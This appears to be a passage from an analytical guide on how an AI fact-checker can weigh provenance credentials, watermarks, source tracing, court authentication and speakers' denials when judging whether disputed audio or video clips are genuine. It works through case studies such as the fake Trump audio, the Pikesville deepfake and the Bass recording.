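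Platforms also differ in which signals they read. In March 2026, the publication Indicator tested how social networks label AI content. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the press industry's metadata standards body, IPTC, reports that in this test Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field that IPTC maintains, which the other three platforms apparently don't check. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* adds that Meta does not seem to attach Content Credentials to the output of its AI website, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee.

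These results concern labels, which are only an indirect guide to preservation, because a platform can show a label and then delete the credential, or keep the credential without showing a label. An operator can measure the preservation rate by uploading signed clips to each platform, downloading them and running a validator. If none of 20 credentials survives on a platform, the true survival rate there is probably below about 14%, since a higher rate would leave at least one intact more than 95% of the time. The operator should repeat the test regularly and include clips that people have forwarded or reposted.

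Few recordings ever have a credential. By May 2026, C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies as meeting its standard. C2PA's guidance advises treating content with missing credentials "cautiously". That may suit an agency that expects every photograph from its own staff to have credentials, but an AI fact-checker that followed it would be suspicious of almost every authentic clip on social media.

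### Watermarks and the tools that read them

SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, changes the pixels of images and video, or the frequencies of audio, in ways people can't perceive. A matching detector looks for the pattern. Because the mark is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that would destroy metadata. But it carries much less information than a credential, so OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* presents the two as complementary. OpenAI now puts both in the images it generates.

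Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join them. Publicly available tools differ in which files and companies they cover.

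| Tool | What it accepts | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| OpenAI's Verify | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials |
| Google's Gemini app | Images and video, among others | SynthID marks from Google's own tools, as of early October 2026 |
| Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify | Files with Content Credentials | Content Credentials from any signer |

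*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's detector indicates which segments of an audio or video file contain a mark. This is useful when someone has inserted a few seconds of cloned speech into a real call. But the website has daily limits and bars bulk checking by software, so an automated fact-checker can't send it every clip. OpenAI offers developers an interface for checking files, with higher limits for projects such as fact-checking, but it finds only OpenAI's own signals.

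A Lead Stories fact-check from the same month, *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), shows why the choice of tool matters. On 30 September an account on X posted a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier. Hive Moderation's detector scored a nine-second clip 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checkers then uploaded a still image to OpenAI's Verify, which found a SynthID mark, so they concluded that the video came from OpenAI's tools. The Gemini app would not have recognised the mark, because at the time it could read only Google's marks.

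The method needs more care with clips of people speaking. A mark in a still image shows that an OpenAI tool probably processed that image. Someone may have used AI to make only the thumbnail, or generated one picture and animated it with another company's software. Neither possibility matters much for a clip of a bear, but a real speech can have an AI-made thumbnail. A fact-checker should test several frames from the moment the person says the disputed words, and test the soundtrack separately.

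A mark doesn't show how much of a file AI made. OpenAI warns that its signals can't distinguish generating a file from editing one that a user uploaded. A photography competition can disqualify an entry for any AI involvement, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) mentions a winner who lost the prize after a SynthID mark was found. But if a journalist used an AI tool to sharpen a dark video of a minister's speech, the mark is correct even though the minister did say the words.

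### How marks get lost

DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that a version of SynthID for images detected 99.72% of marked images, even after the worst alterations they tried, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37% of marked images. These are the developer's own results for still images, and the public website has no published error rates.

Those figures apply only to images that had a mark in the first place. In the formulas for detectors, a clean result would multiply the odds that a file is marked by about 0.003, but this isn't near-proof that the file isn't synthetic. Many generators don't use SynthID, and no company adds a mark to the output when a forger runs a downloaded voice-cloning model at home.

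Older AI-generated clips may also lack watermarks and provenance metadata. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database found that the developers' version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither its visible watermark nor Content Credentials. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, but its videos can circulate for years. The report also describes online services that remove the visible watermark.

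Invisible watermarks can also weaken. OpenAI lists heavy compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the causes, and for audio it recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds. A six-second soundbite, like the one of Benjamin Netanyahu at the United Nations, is shorter than that. False alarms are also possible, though Google describes them as very rare.

### Why finding a signal and finding none are not opposites

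The ratios below are rough illustrations based on invented rates. They apply to one kind of clip, a leaked call from an unknown source on social media, with a starting probability of 20% that the person said the words.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability after starting from 20% | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator's mark | 0.08 | 2% | Few real recordings pass through an AI tool |
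| No mark | 1.25 | 24% | Many fakes never had a mark, or lost it |
| A trusted capture credential | 5 | 56% | Forgers seldom have one, but re-recorded sound can |
| No credential | 0.99 | 20% | Almost no clips on social media have one |

The first two ratios assume that 30% of synthetic clips come from generators that add marks, and that the fact-checker's tools find the mark in 80% of those. So 24% of synthetic clips test positive. For clips that aren't synthetic, the figure is 0.6%, mostly because someone has processed a real recording with an AI tool. As in the earlier example with a detector, suppose that 5% of the calls with genuine remarks are synthetic recreations, and that 90% of the calls with false remarks are synthetic. Then:

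- the chance of a mark if the person said the words is 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 0.6% = 1.8%
- the chance of a mark if the person didn't is 0.9 × 24% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 21.7%

The chance of finding a mark is 1.8% if the recording is real and 21.7% if it is fake, a ratio of 0.08. The chances of finding no mark are 98.2% and 78.3%, a ratio of 1.25. In this example the ratio for a mark depends more on how often people process real recordings with AI than on the watermark's false alarms, and nobody has good figures for how common that processing is.

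The table is based on the assumption that a trusted credential accompanies 1% of calls with genuine remarks and 0.2% of calls with false ones when they reach the fact-checker. The ratio is then 5 if a credential is present and 99 / 99.8, or 0.99, if it isn't. A credential should get a higher ratio on a video of the minister speaking in a hall, because a filmed screen is easier to spot than replayed sound. The ratio would fall if the public came to trust credentials, since forgers would then have more reason to obtain them.

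A missing signal is strong evidence when there is good reason to expect one. Suppose a source claims to have recorded the minister on a phone that signs every video, and sends what they say is the original file. If the story is true, the file should have a credential 90% of the time. If it is false, perhaps 30% of such files would have one. The likelihood ratio for a missing credential, comparing a true story with a false one, is then 10 / 70, or about 0.14. Before relying on this ratio, the fact-checker should rule out an innocent cause, such as a messaging app that converted the file on the way.

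Sometimes a file has both a trusted capture credential and a generator's watermark, and both can be correct. A phone that films an AI-generated video on a screen will sign the recording, and the watermark in the original video may survive the filming. The fact-checker should not dismiss the watermark just because the credential has stronger cryptography. Most likely, the phone recorded something synthetic, or someone edited a real recording with an AI tool.

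A watermark and a credential from the same generator shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. An image from ChatGPT has both, so once a fact-checker has found one, finding the other adds almost nothing.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

Laws that require marks could make the absence of a mark more informative. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. As passed in 2024, it set a start date of 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. OpenAI now watermarks the text that ChatGPT produces in the EU to comply. OpenAI and several other large developers have also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content.

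California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large generators. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start date to 2 August 2026. Under the same amendment, large platforms have duties from January 2027, including not knowingly stripping provenance data, and makers of cameras and phones have duties from January 2028. Legislators may move these dates again, so an operator should check the current law before assuming that a generator must mark its output or that a platform must keep the mark.

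If 90% of synthetic clips came from generators that add marks, instead of the 30% in the example, finding no mark on the leaked call would multiply the odds that the person said the words by about 2.7, raising the probability from 20% to about 41%. The law is unlikely to bring marking to that level among the most damaging fakes, because their makers can choose a tool that adds no mark. It will probably have more effect on parodies and careless reposts.

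Text watermarks will do little to help verify disputed quotations. The EU code exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and most quotations are far shorter. In OpenAI's tests of longer text, with the false alarm rate set at 1%, detection ranged from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish. The company later strengthened the mark for some languages. Even a detected mark wouldn't count against a written statement that a politician's office drafted with ChatGPT and the politician then issued.

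## Tracing a clip to its source and finding other records of the event

Most clips carry no usable mark or credential, so a fact-checker often learns more by tracing a clip to its source than by examining the file. Better voice generators also do little to weaken evidence about a clip's origin.

Fact-checkers already rely mostly on verifying sources. In the earlier edition of van Ess's tally, ImageWhisperer lists the method behind each fact-check. Fact-checkers settled 1,268 of the 2,189 claims by verifying the source, 274 with AI detection tools, 263 from visual artifacts, 131 with reverse image searches and 32 with official records.

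Those counts partly reflect which cases get checked. More than two thirds of the claims involved no AI, and many were written claims with no recording for a detector to examine. Fact-checkers settled 537 claims with detection tools or visual artifacts. If all of those involved AI, they would make up 79% of the claims that did, so examining the file may have been the main method for checking AI fakes. Fact-checkers also prefer claims they can settle, so they seldom write about a leaked call with no traceable source.

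The labels are also rough. Gemini gave each claim one label and put only seven claims under "multiple methods", but PolitiFact used detectors, expert listeners and a search for the publisher in a single article on the fake Clinton audio.

### The procedure

An AI fact-checker with search tools can work through these steps in order:

1. Find the earliest posting. Search for still frames, distinctive phrases from the soundtrack and the caption, then sort the results by date. Include web archives, because accounts disappear.
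2. Find the longest version, and compare it with the clip sentence by sentence.
3. Check the stated place and date against the speaker's schedule, the backdrop and any news that the speaker mentions.
4. Look for other cameras, such as a broadcaster's, the venue's own or phones in the audience.
5. Look for an official transcript from a parliament, a press office or the event's host. A text released before a speech shows only what the speaker planned to say.
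6. Find people who were present, or reporters who have spoken to them.

The longest version of a broadcast speech is often enough to settle questions about a clip, as the full address was for the clip of Benjamin Netanyahu at the United Nations. A leaked call usually has no other recording or transcript, so the earliest posting and the people on the call matter much more.

### The "leaked" Trump audio

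On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Two days later, someone posted a "leaked" recording on Facebook in which Donald Trump seems to shout that his advisers must not release the files on Jeffrey Epstein, and that they can start a war for all he cares. The post drew more than two million views.

Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, matched the shouting to a TikTok video from 18 November 2025, more than six weeks before the capture. Lead Stories and Snopes had found a similar version from 5 November. An archived copy of the 5 November version shows the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and the person behind the TikTok account told Snopes that the videos were AI-generated.

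The November date proves that nobody recorded the outburst around the time of the capture. It does not prove by itself that the audio is fake, because a president can discuss a war two months before taking military action. The evidence that AI made the audio is the watermark and the uploader's admission. The TikTok account has since disappeared, so a system that searched only live pages could have missed the version that showed the audio was AI-generated.

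The second half of the Facebook clip was genuine. A reporter asks Trump whether he is all right, and he replies that he had been shouting at people "because they were stupid about something". Heard next to the fake half, his reply seems to confirm it. A longer version shows that the exchange took place on 17 November and that the reporter was asking why he sounded hoarse. In it, Trump says he had been shouting during trade talks with a foreign country. The two halves had different origins, so a fact-checker had to trace each one separately.

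### The *Panorama* edit

The BBC's edit of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 joined genuine passages from more than 50 minutes apart. According to informitv's *BBC apologises to President Trump* (2025), viewers on 28 October 2024 heard Trump appear to say that he would walk to the Capitol with the crowd, and then continue, "And we fight. We fight like hell." BusinessDay reports that in the same speech he urged supporters to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women", and that a leaked internal memo brought the edit to light.

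Software could catch a splice like this one by transcribing the clip, finding each sentence in a transcript of the full speech, and noting when the speaker said it. If two sentences are a second apart in the clip but 50 minutes apart in the speech, the clip has been cut.

News reports routinely shorten speeches, so the fact-checker also has to check whether a cut changed the meaning. In its retraction, reprinted in Press Gazette's *BBC apologises but doesn't offer compensation to Trump over Panorama edit*, the BBC conceded that its edit did change the meaning, because viewers could wrongly conclude that Trump had directly called for violence.

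The full speech had been public since 2021, but the BBC published its correction more than a year after the broadcast. A reputable broadcaster's name on a clip is good evidence that the speaker said each sentence, but weaker evidence that the speaker said them together. A fact-checker should therefore compare the excerpt with the full speech, whoever broadcast it.

### The Pikesville recording

Tracing a clip sometimes leads to an anonymous account. This happened with a 2024 recording, analysed by Hany Farid, in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* describes how investigators traced the recording further. On 16 January someone emailed the sound file from a Gmail account to three teachers, and about half an hour later it was on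 social media.

A detective subpoenaed Google and obtained the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) used to create the account. The address led to a relative of Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, and the account's recovery phone number led to Darien himself. Darien was one of the three recipients, and Eiswert had been investigating him over a suspected theft.

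These records tie Darien to the email, but they don't by themselves show that he made the recording. The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that police also alleged he had used the school system's network to access AI tools. The school system later said investigators had verified that he made the audio with AI. Darien took a plea deal and received a four-month sentence.

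Analysis of the sound alone was less conclusive. Catalin Grigoras, a forensic audio specialist at the University of Colorado, worked from copies posted online because nobody gave him the original file. He found no traces of an AI-generated voice and thought someone had added background noise to hide the editing. Farid's model had classified the recording as AI-generated, but Grigoras could not say whether AI had made it. He did conclude that it was not an original recording, because the voice spoke for 44 seconds without a breath and the file had six major breaks.

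An AI fact-checker can't subpoena Google, so for the three months before the police announced their findings in April, it could have reported only reasons for doubt. Billy Burke, who represented Eiswert's union, raised one almost at once, pointing out that the audio seemed to be part of a conversation but had no other voice and no background noise. If there was a conversation, somebody else took part, and a fact-checker should ask who.

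### How to weigh silence

Often a search finds no other record of the remark. That silence is evidence only to the extent that a report would have existed if the remark were real:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − chance of a report if the person said it) / (1 − chance of a report if the person did not)

A "report" here means a record other than the clip and its copies. The chances below are invented, and each case starts from a 20% probability that the person said the words.

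| Occasion | Chance of a report if said | Chance of a report if not said | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability after finding no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televised rally | 98% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Conference call with 40 donors | 30% | 0.5% | 0.70 | 15% |
| Private call between two people | 2% | 0.2% | 0.98 | 19.7% |

Of 1,000 startling quotations like the one from the rally, 200 would be real. Only 4 of those (2%) would go unreported, compared with 792 of the 800 false ones (99%), so a lack of reports lowers the odds that the quotation is real from 1:4 to about 1:200. For the private call, the probability of finding no reports is 0.98 if the quotation is real and 0.998 if it is false, so their absence barely changes the probability that it is real. A chatbot that replies in both cases that there are "no credible reports" misleads the user about the private call.

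The 98% depends on the remark being newsworthy. Reporters would cover a threat to jail an opponent but not a dull sentence about road repairs, though a full transcript should contain both. The figure also depends on how many of the existing reports the system's search finds. If it finds only 60%, the chance of finding one for a real remark falls from 98% to about 59%. The ratio becomes 0.41, and the probability that the remark is real after an empty search is about 9% instead of 0.5%.

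An operator can estimate that 60% by searching for remarks from similar rallies that the press is known to have covered. A search ten minutes after the rally will find less coverage than one the next day. A chatbot with no search tool and training data from before the rally can't check for coverage, so its not knowing of any is not evidence that there was none.

### Fifty copies of one file

Suppose fifty accounts have posted the same recording of a minister's private call. The first post deserves the weight of any unsourced recording. The others add almost no evidence, because once the first is up, people are about as likely to share a startling clip whether or not the minister made the remark.

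A system that counts search results makes a large error when the posts all copy one file, which anyone could have made. Suppose it treats each post as independent and slightly favourable evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Fifty posts then multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 50, or about 9,100, which raises a starting probability of 20% to 99.96%.

Counting pages that contain the quotation is also unreliable because fact-checks repeat false quotations to refute them. Briceño's article quotes the fake Trump audio, so a simple count would include it among the supporting sources.

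People make the same mistake. Alfie Malone, who lives in Baltimore, told the BBC that he saw members of his community posting the Pikesville clip, checked it against other recordings of Eiswert, found that the voices sounded the same, and shared it. But the posts were copies of the same clip, so they weren't independent evidence, and a cloned voice would also sound like Eiswert. One version was nearing two million views within hours, around 60 times the population of Pikesville, so hardly any of those viewers could have known anything about the conversation.

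A system should group its results by origin before it weighs them, so that it doesn't count copies of one recording as independent evidence. Copies tend to begin and end at the same moment, have the same crop and background noise, and repeat the same caption mistakes. Twenty newspapers that print one agency's report also form a single group. In doubtful cases, the system can ask whether a source would still exist if the original file had never appeared. A second phone recording from another part of the hall would still exist, and so would notes taken by a reporter who was there.

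A record that passes this test can be very strong evidence. If a second recording of a speech in a crowded hall would turn up 50% of the time for a real remark and 1% of the time for an invented one, finding one multiplies the odds that the remark is real by 50. The ratio is much lower for a phone call, because a forger can easily make a second version of the audio.

An AI fact-checker should also count each discovery only once when several articles debunk the same clip. PolitiFact, Lead Stories and Snopes all reported on the Trump audio, but PolitiFact credits the other two for finding the 5 November version, and Snopes is the source for the uploader's statement about using AI.

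The more widely a clip of a supposed rally speech is reposted, the more the lack of a second video counts against it. If millions of people have seen the clip, some of them were probably at the rally or have friends who were.

### How US courts authenticate recordings

American courts rely heavily on witnesses to decide whether a recording is genuine. Federal Rule of Evidence 901, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires the party offering a recording to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. Testimony from somebody who heard the words can be enough, as can the opinion of somebody who knows the speaker's voice. The person identifying the voice need not be an expert, and may have become familiar with it only after the recording was made. A caller giving a name over the telephone is not enough to authenticate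 the call.

Colorado's courts have a similar rule. In the murder case *Gonzales v. People*, a detective identified the defendant's voice on a recorded message, but nobody testified that the recording process was reliable. According to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage, the court held that identifying the voice was enough when there was no evidence of alteration.

*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 Virginia case, shows how this works when someone alleges an AI fake. The case involved neighbours, not public figures, but the evidence resembles that for a leaked call. Burnley had signed a settlement that barred him from contacting his neighbour Walburn's employer. In June 2024, a caller using the name Tyrone Jackson made derogatory statements about Walburn to that employer, which recorded the call. Burnley argued that the voice was either someone else's or an AI clone of his own.

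*Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) describes the two sworn declarations that persuaded the court the recording was authentic. A manager at the company explained how it had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and swore that the copy was exact. Walburn swore that he recognised Burnley's voice from two or three conversations four or five years earlier and from hearing him outside.

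The judge then had to decide whether Burnley was the caller, and he relied on more than the voice. Burnley had previously sworn that he made nearly identical accusations to Walburn's former employer, and declined to deny the call under oath. Walburn also argued that the caller knew his home address and where he parked his work truck, as eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) reports.

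The manager's declaration is good evidence that nobody altered the file after the call, but it could not exclude a caller who used a voice clone. Walburn's recognition of the voice is even weaker evidence against a clone. Suppose an acquaintance identifies the real speaker 95% of the time and mistakes an ordinary stranger for the speaker 5% of the time, which gives recognition a likelihood ratio of 19. If the acquaintance would also accept a good clone 90% of the time, and half of all false recordings use clones, the ratio drops to 95 / 47.5, or 2. Somebody who was in the room when the minister spoke is a far better witness, because their memory of the event doesn't depend on the recording.

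Courts can admit a recording on weak evidence that it is genuine because admitting it does not settle the question. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find it authentic. The other side can then cross-examine witnesses and call experts, and the jury weighs the recording with everything else. So a judge who thought a recording only 40% likely to be genuine could still properly let the jury hear it. An AI fact-checker's answer goes straight to the user without those later checks, so a 40% probability is far too low for it to say that a politician spoke the words.

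*United States v. Belt*, a murder case decided in 2026, shows how much the two standards can differ. Favro reports in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* that the home security video had gaps of up to 22 minutes, and that a car ran over the victim during one of them. The appeals court applied a "low bar" and upheld the video's admission because it matched eyewitness accounts of the vehicles, a fire and the arrival of the police. The court left the jury to weigh the gaps. Judge Jane Kelly dissented and would have ordered a new trial. Judge Ralph Erickson later argued that courts should be stricter now that AI can generate video.

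The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a stricter test for disputed recordings. A party alleging an AI fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's notes, a witness who knows the speaker may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. The committee is holding the draft back, partly because few courts have faced the problem. *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (Esquire Solutions, 2026) summarises a survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges had encountered a deepfake challenge.

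When an AI fact-checker reads that a court "authenticated" a recording, it should therefore find out whether the judge only admitted it or a judge or jury went on to find that the person said the words. In *Burnley* the judge did both. The same caution applies to recordings that prosecutors have relied on. Esquire Solutions describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The fabrication came to light only at the informant's sentencing hearing.

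## What the speaker's denial or confirmation is worth

The judge in *Burnley* took into account that Burnley would not deny the call under oath. Politicians who deny a clip are hardly ever under oath, and a false denial on social media has much lighter consequences for them than perjury would. The weight an AI fact-checker should give a denial depends on how much more likely it is to come from someone who didn't say the words than from someone who did.

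### Why a bare denial changes so little

Suppose a damaging clip of a minister is widely reported, and the odds that the minister said the words start at 1 to 4. The rates below are invented.

| What the minister does | Chance if the minister said it | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 17% |
| Admits it | 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 97% |
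| Does neither | 5% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 40% |

Out of 1,000 such clips, 200 are real and 800 are not. Speakers deny 160 of the real clips and 784 of the others, so 17% of denied clips are real. Only about 31 clips lead to an admission, and 30 of those are real. A denial is weak evidence because nearly everyone in the minister's position would issue one whether or not the clip was real, but an admission is strong evidence because hardly anyone admits to a damaging remark they never made.

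Public figures occasionally confirm things they never said. An aide may apologise before asking the minister, or a minister who gives five speeches a week may trust a convincing recording over a vague memory. An apology such as "I'm sorry if anyone was offended" is not an admission. An admission is strong evidence only when it harms the speaker. If a quotation is popular, 99% of politicians who said it might claim it, but so might 30% of those who didn't. Such a claim would have a likelihood ratio of 3.3, which would raise a 20% probability that the quotation is real to only 45%.

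Silence, the last row of the table, is the least reliable signal. Politicians often ignore fakes to avoid spreading them, and a deputy mayor may not have heard about the clip yet. If few people have seen a clip, silence should barely change the odds.

The 80% also varies between people. If a politician has usually admitted embarrassing remarks, and would deny a real one only 30% of the time, a denial has a ratio of about 0.3 and lowers a 20% probability that the recording is real to 7%. But an AI fact-checker needs a decent number of settled cases before it treats one politician's denials as more credible than another's. Without them, it would probably favour politicians who are described kindly in its training data.

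A starting probability that comes from past clips that the target denied already reflects the denial, which shouldn't count again.

### What makes a denial informative

A denial is useful to the extent that a liar would avoid making it. Suppose the minister claims to have been on a flight at the time of the supposed call, and names the flight. Perhaps 25% of wrongly accused ministers could offer a detail like that, and 3% of guilty ones would risk inventing it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.12, which lowers a 20% chance that the call is genuine to 3%. Once somebody checks the flight, the result should replace this estimate, since a confirmed flight is an alibi and an invented one counts heavily against the minister.

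The timing of a denial matters when more evidence is likely to turn up. A minister who falsely denies a remark within an hour doesn't know whether somebody else recorded it, while one who waits a week can fit the denial to whatever has come out. If the remark was made on a call with 40 donors, perhaps only 40% of guilty ministers would risk a quick denial. The ratio would then be about 0.41, and a quick denial would lower the probability that the minister made the remark from 20% to 9%. On a call between two people, a quick denial is nearly as safe for a liar as a slow one.

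A fact-checker also has to look at what the person denies, because a denial is useful only if it covers the words as well as the clip or its caption. "That video is fake" disputes the video but not necessarily the words. Chuck Schumer could truthfully have said it about the Republican advert, even though he had given the quoted sentence to a reporter. A speaker who says "They took me out of context" is admitting to the words. "I don't remember saying that" is not a denial, and neither was Junichi Fukuda's remark that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his own.

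Who makes the denial also matters. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, an essay for the Brennan Center for Justice, point out that a candidate can leave the denial to staff or supporters, which does less damage to the candidate's reputation if the denial turns out to be false. They also separate direct claims that a clip is AI-generated from indirect ones, such as a complaint that nobody knows what to trust. An indirect claim should get less weight than a flat denial. It may even be slight evidence that the clip is real, since a wrongly accused person has good reason to say plainly that it is false.

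### The Vance and Bass recordings

In March 2025 a muffled recording spread in which a voice like JD Vance's complains that somebody, apparently Elon Musk, is "making me look bad". Abels (2025), in *Why you should be skeptical of that ‘leaked’ audio of JD Vance*, traced the earliest copies to TikTok posts from 23 March. That day Vance's communications director wrote that the audio was "100% fake and most certainly not the Vice President". Vance called it "a fake AI-generated clip" the next day.

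These denials were early, and the first covered the speaker as well as the file. But neither contained anything that could be checked, and an aide and the aide's boss are not independent sources, so together the denials should count for about as much as one bare denial.

The other evidence was stronger than the denial. None of the TikTok users explained where the recording came from, or when and where it was made. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, isolated the voice and ran 20 detection algorithms. Seven gave a higher probability that it was fake, and 13 gave a lower one. Subrahmanian concluded that the audio was likely fabricated and "possibly" AI-generated. He also considered the heavy background noise a sign of manipulation, because forgers have used noise to confuse detectors. The noise is weaker evidence, since a real secret recording would probably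 be noisy too. PolitiFact rated the "leaked audio" claim false. The denial is consistent with all of this, but a fact-checker could have reached much the same view without it.

As of 5 December 2026, far less evidence was available about a recording attributed to Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles. MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) describes a 23-second clip that surfaced on 3 December on VeniceIntel, a social media page about local crime and fraud. In it, a voice resembling Bass's makes disparaging remarks about immigrants. John Alle, the founder of the local group Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that multiple AI tools had verified it.

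Bass responded the next day. According to Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026), she said: "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." She also called the rhetoric in it "deeply offensive to me". Her statements contain no detail that an outsider could check. That doesn't count against her, because the coverage doesn't give a time or place for the supposed remarks, which makes it hard to offer an alibi.

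Neither side's statement settles whether the clip is real. Detectors are too unreliable on social media clips for Alle's "multiple AI" checks to provide much evidence. MyNewsLA calls the clip fake in its first sentence but reports no independent forensic finding, and Newsroom America cites the mayor's office as its source. A system that treated the two articles as separate findings of fakery would count one denial twice.

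An AI fact-checker answering on that date should report that Bass denies the recording and that the coverage doesn't identify who made it or on what occasion. It should not present the words as hers or claim that analysis has proved the clip fake. The quoted passage begins in the middle of a thought, so if the recording is real, a longer version should exist, and whoever first posted the clip should be able to say where it came from. The fact-checker can suggest that the user ask for both.

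### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling an authentic recording fake. They argued that such lies become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes.

In the earlier minister example, when forgery was hard, the tape raised the probability that the minister made the remark to 67%, and a bare denial with a likelihood ratio of 0.82 would lower it to 62%. When forgery is easy, the probability is about 2% even before the minister responds. A guilty minister benefits because the tape is much weaker evidence than it used to be, though the denial is no stronger. This is true even if everyone in the audience reasons perfectly.

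Politicians and lawyers have used versions of this defence. Goldstein and Lohn mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who dismissed recordings of offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had authenticated them. They also mention an Indian politician who insisted that embarrassing audio was AI-generated, although research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court shouldn't use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes.

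Speakers sometimes admit that a recording is real and later question it. Donald Trump apologised within hours of the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2016, and reportedly suggested the following year that it wasn't authentic. An apology made against the speaker's own interests is much stronger evidence than a later, self-serving doubt, so the later statement should hardly change a fact-checker's estimate of whether the tape is authentic.

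### Do false claims of fakery work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real story about one of four former politicians, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. Some then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician, and the others saw none.

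The researchers wrote two kinds of false claim. One stressed that people can no longer tell what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

Both false claims of misinformation reduced opposition to the politician among people who had read the transcript. In the first study, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. When the study was repeated in November 2022, opposition fell from 58% without a response to about 49% with a false claim. The claims won over some supporters of the other party as well as the politician's own.

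With video, however, a claim of fakery showed a gain over silence in only one of four comparisons across two studies. In that comparison, the claim blamed opponents, and the survey was taken just after the 2022 midterm elections.

These results measure support, but a fact-checker cares more about belief. Only the fifth study, which used text alone, asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response from the politician, 44% thought so, compared with 35% to 36% of those who read a false denial. Three earlier studies asked a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. If we treat the 44% and 36% as one person's probabilities, the drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, not far from the 0.82 in the table. This comparison is loose because the percentages are shares of people, but it suggests that readers were not especially gullible.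 The researchers had removed most clues about which outlet reported the story, so readers had little to weigh against the denial.

The dividend may come partly from denial itself rather than from the word "misinformation." In another of the studies, Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation produced more support than apologizing, but its lead over a simple denial was small enough to be chance. The dividend may also be fragile. In the second study, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim wiped out the gain, though the gain there was small to begin with.

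Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 participants in Germany, most of them students, real footage of one of two American state legislators slurring their words, with a claim that the legislator was drunk. Participants then read either a false statement that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated the legislators' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, and at 3.0 each after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

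| | Schiff and colleagues, video tests | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | About 3,400 American adults | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| What the video shows | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech |
| False claim compared with | No response | An apology |
| Outcome measured | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
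| Result | A gain in one of four tests | A large gain for both politicians |

The comparison condition probably explains much of the disagreement. An apology for being drunk confirms the drunkenness, and in odds terms an admission changes people's beliefs far more than a denial does. The German experiment would therefore have found a large gap even if the deepfake claim had no effect and the apology caused all the harm. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the effect (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through people's belief that the video was fake. They suggest adding a condition with no response to separate the effect of the deepfake claim from that of the apology.

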